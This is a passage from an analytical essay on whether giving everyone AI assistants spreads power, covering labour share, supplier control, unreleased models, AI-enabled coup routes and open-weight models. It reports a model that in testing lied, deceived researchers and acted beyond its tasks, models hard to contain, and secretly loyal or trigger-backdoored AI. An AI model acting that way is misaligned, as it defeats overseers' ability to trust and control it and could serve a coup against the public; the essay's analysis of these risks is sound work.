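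Hadshar argues that labour is unusual because nobody can take it away from a person, even by locking them up. It has also limited what the powerful could do, though often only weakly, because large projects needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, as 80,000 Hours notes, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million.

An assistant could replace some of this leverage if its user could hire it out. But when everybody can rent the same AI worker, nobody has a reason to pay extra for one person's. The price would fall towards the cost of running it, and much of that money would go to whoever owned the compute. But Hadshar's argument depends on AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work. She said that if AI stayed at the level it had reached when she spoke, she would expect power to become only moderately more concentrated, within the historical range.

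### Workers' share of income

If AI were already reducing the need for workers, their share of income should be falling, and it is. Workers received 52.8% of American business income in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share on record (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The share peaked at 66.2% in 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). By another measure, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all domestic income in the third quarter, while corporate profits took a record share (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026).

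AI is unlikely to be the main cause so far of the fall in labor's share of US income, because much of the fall came before ChatGPT existed. A Federal Reserve official, Barr, said in November that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that even the economy's recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Economists disagree about how much of the long decline comes from weaker bargaining power, automation, and changes in how businesses record their income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*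 (2026).

The figures don't show that assistants have helped workers, either. Four years after ChatGPT's release, employees as a group receive a smaller share of what the economy produces. Their share might have fallen further without assistants, and a smaller share of a growing economy can still mean higher pay. But if assistants had greatly strengthened workers against employers, we would expect some sign of it in these figures.

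Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% from oil and Norway about 30%. By that test, the rich democracies were far from the intelligence curse in 2022, and a large shift from taxes on wages to taxes on AI companies would be a warning sign.

### Starting firms, organising and scrutinising officials

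Cheap AI could also give people new leverage by letting them do alone what used to take an organisation. The best evidence concerns new businesses. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) used registration records for more than 12.8 million new Chinese firms and found that the number of new firms rose substantially after ChatGPT's launch in regions with more AI expertise. Small and first-time founders accounted for the entire rise, and their firms had fewer shareholders and smaller management teams.

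An employee who could plausibly start a firm can more credibly threaten to leave than one who couldn't, so this is some evidence for the fourth premise. But the timing weakens this evidence, because China abandoned its strict Covid controls within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and regions with many AI specialists may have recovered faster for other reasons. Comparing regions reduces this problem but can't remove it.

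Starting a firm is also easier than making it succeed. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) studied more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, and people working alone drove most of the increase. But many of these launches were low-commitment experiments, and teams dominated the top of the site's rankings even more than before. More one-person firms that rarely grow probably pose little threat to large incumbents, although a few exceptions could matter a great deal.

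The claim that assistants help people organise rests more on argument than on data. Hadshar thinks AI tools could help a majority coordinate much faster than in the past, which might make it more powerful than ever. She also notes that a tool that helps citizens coordinate would work just as well for people planning a coup. Some groups in the Paliskara experiments struggled, which suggests that coordination takes more than faster communication.

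Software has helped people scrutinize officials before. In 2016, Brazilian volunteers built Rosie, a program that checked the expense claims of members of Congress and posted suspicious ones on Twitter. At least one member repaid money for meals. Rosie was much simpler than today's assistants, and a small team could now build something similar in days. But Rosie worked because Brazil published the claims, which an assistant can't make a government do, and because newspapers and voters could embarrass the members it caught.

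Individuals may have better prospects against online platforms, which decide what their users see and can buy. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents could greatly reduce this power. An agent that compares every shop for its user has no reason to favour the products a platform promotes, as long as it works for the user. It also needs access to the platform, which Pickle no longer has on KakaoTalk.

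## What the owners of the models still control

An agent can weaken a platform's hold on a user only as far as the agent's maker allows. The second premise of the access argument is that people's assistants will be about as capable as what institutions use, and the third is that assistants will serve their users. Both depend on suppliers' decisions. A supplier that gains a billion users still makes those decisions, and each one then affects more people.

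### What a supplier can do however many people use its model

A supplier can withhold its best model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, expecting it to be much better at working without human help. It cancelled that release after internal tests, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

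A model's owner can also choose who gets it first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, would go to selected partners for defensive work under a scheme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic briefed senior officials in several American agencies before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, and later gave government partners access, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The public benefited too, because the partners could repair software that millions of people use. But a hospital or foreign government outside the scheme couldn't check its own systems with Mythos.

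A supplier can change how an assistant behaves for everyone at once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users, and the assistant began flattering people and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI hadn't intended this. Complaints from many users led it to start undoing the update three days later, but users couldn't restore the old version themselves.

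Suppliers also set prices and usage limits. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits on its paid Claude plans, starting a month later, and said they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. The heaviest users could pay for more usage, use Claude less or leave.

Model owners can cut customers off. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic ended most of the direct access to Claude that it had sold to Windsurf, which makes a programming tool. News outlets were reporting that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. The decision also affected programmers who had chosen Windsurf partly for Claude, through no fault of their own.

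Finally, a supplier can usually see what people ask. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its systems flag conversations in which someone seems to be planning to hurt others, that staff review them, and that it may tell the police if the danger is imminent. Outsiders can also get access to these records. From May to September 2025, a court order in a copyright case required OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted. The private mode Zuckerberg promises would prevent Meta from seeing what people ask, if it works as he describes.

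Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this kind of power "private governance". A company's contract terms and technical choices set conditions that matter to society, and the people affected can't negotiate them. Marciniak thinks the danger to people's rights is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. Windsurf's customers faced only some of these problems, since they could switch to another model the same day. Somebody whose agent has spent two years handling their bank account, medical appointments and tax would come much closer to facing all four.

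### How far ahead the unreleased models are

For the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. The evidence consists of examples: an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

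These results are extraordinary, but they don't measure how large the gap is. A laboratory can give its own model more compute, more attempts and better-informed instructions than a subscriber can, so part of the difference may come from how people used the models. A fair comparison would give both models the same tasks and resources, and outsiders can do that only if the company gives them access to its model.

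Anthropic did so with Mythos. In April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which the public could already use, completed 16. Mythos also carried out the whole attack in three attempts out of ten, which no earlier model had ever done. For an attacker, this matters more than the moderate lead in average steps, because getting halfway into a network may be worth nothing.

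The gap can also be measured in time. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that companies use models internally for months before the public gets them. OpenAI's cancelled model would have come out about a month after its predecessor, and the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The cancellation therefore probably delayed the next improvement by weeks.

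How much a delay matters depends on how fast models improve. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of a software task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In 2025 it found that the length of task leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that length doubles every *d* months, a model that is *m* months ahead can handle tasks 2^(*m*/*d*) times as long.

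| Delay before the public gets the model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |

At the historical pace of progress, a company with a six-month lead has a model that is better than its customers' but recognisably similar. The last column illustrates what could happen if AI did most of the work of improving AI. Forethought expects progress to speed up at that point, so a delay of a few months could become an enormous difference in capability. A company could then keep the same release schedule and leave the public much further behind.

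Safety is a good reason to delay a release. In testing, GPT-6.1 Astra failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. An assistant like that doesn't serve whoever uses it, so releasing it to everybody would have given them equal access to a product that didn't satisfy the third premise. Some of Mills's sources say the strongest models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

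A company that decides not to release a model still has to decide whether to keep using it. If it stops, nobody has the capability, but if it continues, only a few people have it and the safety problem remains. Mills reports that staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." One proposal is for the companies to keep the models and sell their output through products for science, mathematics and business. The public would get many of the benefits, including new medicines, but without Zuckerberg's balance of power among people with equal capability.

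### Would public access prevent an AI-enabled coup?

Forethought's report considers how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state, even an established democracy. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes, and access to assistants would affect each differently.

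The first is an AI workforce openly loyal to one leader. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, but an army of robots trained to obey the head of state would not refuse unless somebody had built it to. Leaders could push for this loyalty openly because they already have legitimate authority over the institutions involved. In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems across the executive branch must put presidential directives first. In another, a military under pressure from a rival power hurriedly buys robots and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict.

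In a country that still has human soldiers, a widely owned technology can help defeat a coup. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle went on the radio and forbade soldiers to obey them. Many conscripts heard him on their own transistor radios and stayed in barracks or obstructed their officers, and the coup collapsed within days. Assistants could help more than radios did by telling soldiers which orders are illegal and what other units are doing. But the radios mattered because the generals needed the conscripts. Where machines do the fighting, informing the public doesn't reduce the plotters' forces.

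Public access might still help earlier, while a government is deciding what to buy. A journalist with a good assistant could read a thousand pages of procurement documents and notice that one office would control the robots. That requires the documents to be public, which military contracts often aren't. Forethought proposes changing the systems themselves, so that military AI comes from several suppliers and no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

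The second route is a hidden loyalty, where an AI system passes its tests and appears to serve its buyer but works for someone else. According to the paper, the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. The executive would first replace the staff with obedient AI systems, then tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until one of them controlled weapons for an army that didn't know about it. In 2025 this would have been very hard to do unnoticed, because training a model took many people.

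When many people use a model, they are quite likely to notice crude favouritism. In July 2025 people noticed that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects. Grok displayed its reasoning, so anyone could check, and xAI changed the model's instructions within days. If a hidden loyalty appeared at random in one conversation in a million, a billion people each having one conversation a day would encounter it a thousand times daily, and somebody would probably notice.

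A careful plotter would hide a model's secret loyalty behind a trigger that users are unlikely to find. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour from the largest models. If the trigger were a string of ten random letters, there would be about 141 trillion possibilities, and a billion people each trying a different one every day would need nearly 400 years to try them all. Users of a public assistant would also never see a loyalty that appeared only in military systems.

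Public access could even help this plotter. Forethought points out that secretly loyal systems could mislead their owner's opponents with bad technical and strategic advice. If most lawyers, reporters and opposition politicians used the same company's assistant, a hidden loyalty in that assistant would affect all of them. Rival assistants offer some protection, because a newspaper could ask three of them the same question and compare the answers.

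The argument for universal access is strongest against the third route, exclusive access. A few people might have AI that could invent weapons, break into military systems or plan a takeover, while nobody else had anything comparable. Forethought agrees with Zuckerberg in principle that wide access would help. If everyone had those capabilities, "it would still be hard for a small group to take over", because people could hold one another back.

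Companies will probably withhold the AI capabilities that matter most for a coup for safety, perhaps for a long time, because those capabilities are also the most dangerous to release. Access could narrow inside the companies too. Employees may lose it as models become more dangerous and as AI takes over their work, while a chief executive could insist on unrestricted use and a head of state could demand it on grounds of national security. If a small group directed the research, it might also hide how good the models were.

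Giving everyone an ordinary assistant does little about any of this. Even if the public had the same model, the group in charge could run more copies. Suppose a minister has a million copies running day and night, and each citizen uses one copy for half an hour a day. The minister's copies run for 24 million hours a day, as much as the assistants of 48 million citizens. Forethought thinks AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of expert-level copies by 2030.

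It would help to give the strongest capabilities to several institutions that can check one another, such as legislatures, courts, auditors and rival companies. Project Glasswing was a small step of that kind, since it gave organisations that don't answer to Anthropic access to Mythos. But Anthropic chose them, mostly for the software they look after. A parliament's oversight committee would have had a different reason to be included, but no rule entitled it to access.

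### One supplier or five

In two hypothetical countries of 50 million people, everyone has an equally good assistant. One company supplies everyone in the first country, while five rival companies supply 10 million people each in the second.

In an ordinary year, people in both countries would get the same help with tax forms and homework. The single company could charge more, unless a regulator stopped it, and would hold a record of the whole country's questions. A bad update like OpenAI's in April 2025 would reach 50 million people in the country with one company and 10 million in the country with five, and those 10 million could switch to a competitor that afternoon. But officials could inspect one company more closely than five, and that company would have no competitive pressure to skimp on safety. Someone living in the country with one company could reasonably say the arrangement worked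 well.

Then the president of each country loses an election and refuses to leave office. The government demands that all the AI companies stop their assistants from telling people how to challenge the result or where to protest. It also demands a system that can search telephone records for the protest organisers. Suppose each company has a 30% chance of refusing each demand, whatever the others do.

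| What the government wants | How many companies it needs | Chance it succeeds with one supplier | Chance it succeeds with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| To silence every assistant | All of them | 70% | 17% |
| A system to find the organisers | Any one of them | 70% | 99.8% |

Silencing the assistants is much harder with five companies, since the chance that all five comply is only 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. If one company refuses, its 10 million customers keep an honest assistant, and other people can switch to it if opening an account is quick. But the government is almost certain to get its surveillance system, because it can keep asking until one company agrees. Competition therefore protects people against demands that need every company to cooperate, but makes them more vulnerable when one company is enough.

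The calculation also assumes that the companies decide separately, but a government can force them to act together. During the protests of January 2011, the Egyptian authorities ordered the country's internet providers to disconnect. Five of the main providers went offline within about a quarter of an hour. A smaller one, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online for about three more days. Vodafone said that its licence obliged it to obey. Egypt had competing providers, but that didn't keep most people online. If one threat works equally well on all five AI companies, the figures in the last column go back to 70%.

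Shared equipment can have the same effect. Marciniak observes that several models may depend on a single cloud provider, even in a market with many products. If the five assistants in the second country all ran in one company's data centres, the government would need to persuade only that company. People in either country who had an open-weight model on their own computers would still have an assistant, though a weaker one, whatever the suppliers and the cloud company did.

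The president might not even have to ask if the owner of an AI company were an ally or had ambitions of their own. A sole supplier could have every assistant in the country tell people that the vote count had been fraudulent. With five suppliers, people would hear different accounts and at least know that the claim was disputed. The army would also be safer if its systems came from several makers, since a hidden loyalty in one maker's systems wouldn't affect the others. Forethought judges the risk of a coup to be significantly higher with a single leading project, though still serious with several. It advises governments not to centralise AI development unless they must do so to reduce other dangers.

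The argument for a single supplier therefore holds mostly in ordinary years. It assumes that the officials who inspect the company will still serve the public when that matters most.

### Who controlled whom in the Pentagon dispute

Governments can override companies, and people often give this as a reason not to worry much about the owners of AI. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best test of this argument so far.

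American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they had special versions called Claude Gov, and in July the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these versions gave their users far more independence from Anthropic than the public has.

| | Public Claude | Claude Gov |
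|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic monitor use? | Yes, automatic safeguards look for harmful activity | No, it cannot see prompts or risk scores |
| Can it intervene while the model runs? | In some cases | No, it cannot alter the model or shut it down |
| Who tests a new version before use? | Anthropic and any testers it chooses | The department and cloud providers as well |
| What did the terms forbid in early 2026? | A longer list of uses | Mass surveillance of Americans, lethal autonomous warfare and a few others |

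In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. An independent researcher who met the same refusals when asking about a virus would be unlikely to get that help.

In late 2025 the US defence department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the company that the department had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days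 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep saboteurs out of government systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs began removing Claude. The military gave itself up to six months to do the same. Claude was supporting American operations in Iran at the time, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations.

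Two courts then disagreed about the label, which the department had applied under two different laws. In August the judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The record contained a four-page memorandum but no evidence that Anthropic could tamper with models it had already delivered. Lin accepted that the department could choose its suppliers, but not that it could try to ruin one. The government would probably appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

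In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the 2018 law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had said that it had no remote switch, but the judges answered that it shapes Claude by training each new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

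The majority was right that a supplier that can't change a model after delivery still decides what the next one will do, and that a customer who wants to stay up to date has to accept this. The same is true for every member of the public. But the majority's conclusion is very broad, because every AI company shapes its models through training. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic makes a similar complaint in its request for a rehearing, saying the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because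 it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Neither side fully controlled the other. The government did not make Anthropic drop its two limits, and it never used the Defense Production Act. Anthropic could not keep its place in the military's systems, and it told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Each still wanted something from the other. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. Anthropic's best bargaining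 advantage was its exclusive control of a model that the government couldn't get elsewhere, and such control is also what makes AI companies dangerous.

The dispute also suggests that owners' control can limit government power. One of the two limits protected Americans from mass surveillance by their own government, and it existed only because a private company had written it into a contract. Millions of people had AI assistants, but they had not obtained this limit and could not enforce it. If a country took away all of AI companies' control over how governments use their models, it would remove a check on the government unless legislators put the same limit into law.

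Competition did not protect that limit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI said its agreement had safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a memo to his staff as "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, Hegseth could do without one supplier because he had others, just as the president in the five-company country needed only one company to agree. Companies also have less reason to refuse when refusing means losing the business to a rival.

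The United States is an unusually strong government to test this on. Private investment in AI there exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, but the companies are on its territory and subject to its courts. Segal points out that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models, data or compute in a dispute over tax or content regulation. Malta, which is paying for its residents to use ChatGPT, could not threaten OpenAI with a law like the Defense Production Act. If OpenAI withdrew the service, or the US government told it to, Maltese ministers could complain, look for another supplier or use models they could run themselves.

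## What could be added to access: switching, open models, public supply

If OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Malta, how well people there coped would depend on things that a free subscription doesn't include. They might need to move their assistant's memory to another company, find a good openly published model, or turn to a supplier accountable to them. A government can also act earlier, by deciding which models a company may release. Governments have long experience with such remedies in telephone, electricity and airline policy, and at least a first version of each now exists for AI.

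### Easier switching and equal treatment

Bell's refusal to connect with its competitors had made it hard for customers to leave, and a milder version of the problem remained after its breakup. In 1984 AT&T's customers could make a long-distance call by dialling 1, while its rivals' customers usually had to dial extra digits. The settlement required the local Bell companies to change their exchanges so that dialling 1 reached whichever long-distance company the customer had chosen, an arrangement called equal access.

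Customers chose their long-distance carriers by ballot, starting in Charleston, West Virginia. By September 1986 the conversion to equal access covered 70% of the regional Bell companies' lines. Just before that deadline, the Associated Press's *Equal Access Voting Ends Sunday* reported that AT&T still had about 76% of the interstate market and MCI, its nearest rival, had about 7%, although AT&T's rivals charged less. Analysts credited AT&T's marketing, reputation and "sheer inertia".

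The rules had encouraged the inertia. In most areas AT&T kept every customer who didn't name a company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Finds 80% Prefer Its Service*, and its competitors complained to the FCC. AT&T replied with a survey it had commissioned, in which more than 80% of people wanted AT&T to keep them as customers unless they said otherwise. Later in 1985 the FCC sided with the competitors and made the local phone companies divide undecided customers in proportion to other customers' choices.

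AT&T's share of interstate minutes fell slowly after that, from 84% in the third quarter of 1984 to 51% in late 1997 (Zolnierek, Rangos and Eisner, 1998, *Long Distance Market Shares*). At the end of 1996 it carried half of the minutes but had 63% of the lines, probably because people who made many calls had switched while people with little to save had stayed. Besides equal access, the decline came from rivals building their own networks and undercutting AT&T's prices for years. The gain in competition didn't last. In 2005 SBC, one of the regional Bell companies, bought AT&T and took its name, and a few weeks later Verizon, which had grown out of two others, bought MCI.

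Number portability, the right to keep a telephone number when changing company, has a better-measured effect. Until May 1993, the three digits after 800 in a US toll-free number identified the company that carried the call, so a mail-order firm that switched had to change the number in its catalogues. In *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, Viard compared AT&T contracts that included toll-free calls with contracts that didn't. Portability cut toll-free prices by about 14% for the average customer and had no significant effect on the other services, which had always been portable.

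Letting customers keep their mobile numbers when they switched carriers produced smaller savings. American carriers had to allow this from November 2003, and Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu (2025) found in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* that list prices fell by 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract. Customers also moved towards better networks. Verizon, which had the best service in the data, gained 1.3 percentage points of market share, while AT&T's mobile business, which had the worst, lost 4.2, though both had cut their prices by nearly the same percentage. Light users gained least, as Park (2011) estimated in *The economic impact of wireless number portability* that prices fell by 1% for the smallest plans and 7% for the largest. Cho, Ferreira and Telang (2013) found in *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare* that prices fell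 by at least 4.15% in 15 European countries. Portability lowered prices where moving a number took less than five days and had no visible effect where it took longer.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 went further and made local telephone companies connect with new competitors. Economides, Seim and Viard (2008) estimated in *Quantifying the benefits of entry into local phone service* that the average customer of a new competitor in New York State gained the equivalent of $2.33 a month, or 6.2% of the bill.

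Both remedies now have counterparts for AI assistants. The European Union has begun to require equal treatment of AI assistants on Android phones, which are used by 60% of its mobile users. Google's Gemini can use parts of the phone that rival assistants can't. Under a binding decision of 16 July 2026, users will be able to summon any assistant by voice and have it act inside other apps, for example to book a taxi. Users will start to benefit in July 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). A second decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search services, including chatbots that search the web, from January 2027.

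Google is challenging both decisions in court. It says that people's private searches could reach rivals without enough protection (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). The Commission replies that its anonymisation method has several layers and that Google may assess each recipient's security risk before sharing any data. Search queries are hard to anonymise well, so the privacy concern is real, but it gives Google no reason to keep other assistants off the voice command.

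American law has dealt with contracts more than with the phones themselves, as in the ban on Google's exclusive deals for Gemini. Srinivasan, in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, proposes a broader rule called "assistant neutrality". Manufacturers could ship a phone with a default assistant, but no contract could tie the button or wake word to a single company, and owners could change the assistant quickly in the settings. Assistants would also have to show which sources an answer came from. Given how many customers AT&T kept in 1986, an easy way to change the default may help less than a rule about which company serves the people who never change it.

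Portability for assistants means moving what one assistant knows about its user to another. Anthropic and Google offer import tools, and people can download their conversations from ChatGPT and Claude. European law has for years entitled people to have their data sent directly from one company to another where that is technically feasible, but companies rarely offer this, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026). The initiative, a non-profit supported by Apple, Google and Meta, has written a common format for exporting conversations. Its *AI & Data Portability* says the right should cover the personal data a company uses to customise its assistant as well as the raw chats.

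Conversations are probably easy to move between assistants, but Mozilla.ai complains in *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* that developers can't easily inspect or export individual facts that a provider stores inside its own system. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) argues that the agent now matters more for portability than the model does. A user who moves an agent wants to keep its instructions, tools and permissions, which telephone companies never had to transfer. *The Future of Personal AI*, from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, proposes avoiding the transfer altogether with a memory that the user governs and shares selectively with whichever assistants they like.

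A good import tool can change a supplier's behaviour even if few people use it. Suppose a rival assistant would be worth 10 more a year to a user, but teaching it would take effort the user values at 15. If importing a memory file cuts that effort to 3, the current supplier has to improve its service by 7 to keep the user, whereas before it could have let the service get worse without losing them.

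But easier switching could also lead companies to offer less for free. A company gives its product away partly because it expects people to stay, and a user who can leave easily is worth less to it. Viard explains that theory can't determine which effect is larger, since low switching costs reduce both a supplier's power to overcharge existing customers and its reason to offer bargains to new ones. The second effect should be strongest in a growing market, yet toll-free prices fell while toll-free calling was growing fast. That is encouraging, but toll-free customers all paid for their service, so the telephone data can't rule out that a company losing money on free users would tighten their limits if switching became easier.

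Even if people could switch AI assistants with no difficulty, they could choose only among those that companies decide to offer.

### Models that people can keep

People can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where nobody else can quietly make its answers worse. In mid-2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that could quietly worsen its product's answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. It dropped the policy after researchers objected (Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*).

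*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes other things that only someone who holds a model's weights can do. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, which a company's service doesn't ordinarily reveal. A clinic can keep patient records on its own premises, and speakers of a neglected language can train the model further on their own texts. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, but most of the document is about the risks of publishing them.

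The nearest parallel in telephone history is the expiry of Bell's patent, which let independent companies into the market but left Bell with its long-distance lines. A later case shows the limits of opening up patents more clearly. In 1956, AT&T settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to license its existing patents, nearly 8,000 of them, mostly for free. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that inventions building on those patents rose by about 17%, and that small and young companies accounted for most of the increase. There was no such rise in telephone equipment, where newcomers had few customers to sell to because AT&T still bought almost everything from its own subsidiary.

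Open-weight models may face a similar obstacle. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models accounted for about 80% of use and 96% of revenue, even though open ones were often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance. The commentary attributes this to lock-in, in which applications come to depend on features that only one provider has. Some customers may instead choose closed models because they perform better.

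The gap in quality has been shrinking. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year, and by late 2025 its estimate was about three months. Today's strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and are again some months behind. At the pace METR measured, a model six months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as those the leading model can handle. That comparison leaves out models that companies have not released.

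A model's size determines who can run it, because its parameters have to fit in the computer's fast memory. A common form of compression stores each parameter in half a byte.

| Parameters | Memory needed | What can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 gigabytes | A recent laptop or a good phone |
| 70 billion | 35 gigabytes | An expensive desktop computer |
| 1 trillion, like several of the strongest | 500 gigabytes | A server with several data-centre processors |

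The models that most people can run at home are far weaker than the best ones they could download. Renting a server with eight data-centre processors all year, at $3 an hour per processor, would cost about $210,000, far more than a household would normally pay. But if a thousand people shared it, each would pay $210, less than a year of ChatGPT Plus, and if ten thousand shared it, each would pay $21. Hosting companies already sell this kind of shared access. Several run the same open-weight models and compete on price, so a customer can change supplier without changing model.

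Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think these costs undermine much of the promise of openness. They compare open-weight models to a library that lends every book for free but has grown so large that readers must hire a private guide to find anything. The guide then controls access to books that belong to everyone. Closed companies also learn from how customers use their products, while usage data for an open model is scattered among hundreds of hosts. Some "open" licences contain restrictions or can be revoked by the maker, so the holder may not have a legal right to keep a copy.

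These are good reasons to expect that open weights alone won't produce equal capability, but weaker reasons to think that open weights do nothing about concentrated power. It is hard to threaten a newspaper with losing access to a model if it can rent the same model from ten hosts or, if necessary, run it on its own hardware.

### Does open release arm attackers?

If people can keep their own copies of a model, criminals can too. A single person with a copy can train away the model's safeguards and pass the altered version to everyone else. The model's maker can't see this happening or ban the person responsible. Tse and colleagues point out that even a repaired version protects only those who choose to install it.

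Zuckerberg responds that defenders gain more than attackers. In a 2024 open letter, he argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions with more compute can hold back bad actors who have less. In his 2026 essay, he applies the same idea to hacking, since owners could find weaknesses in their systems before attackers do.

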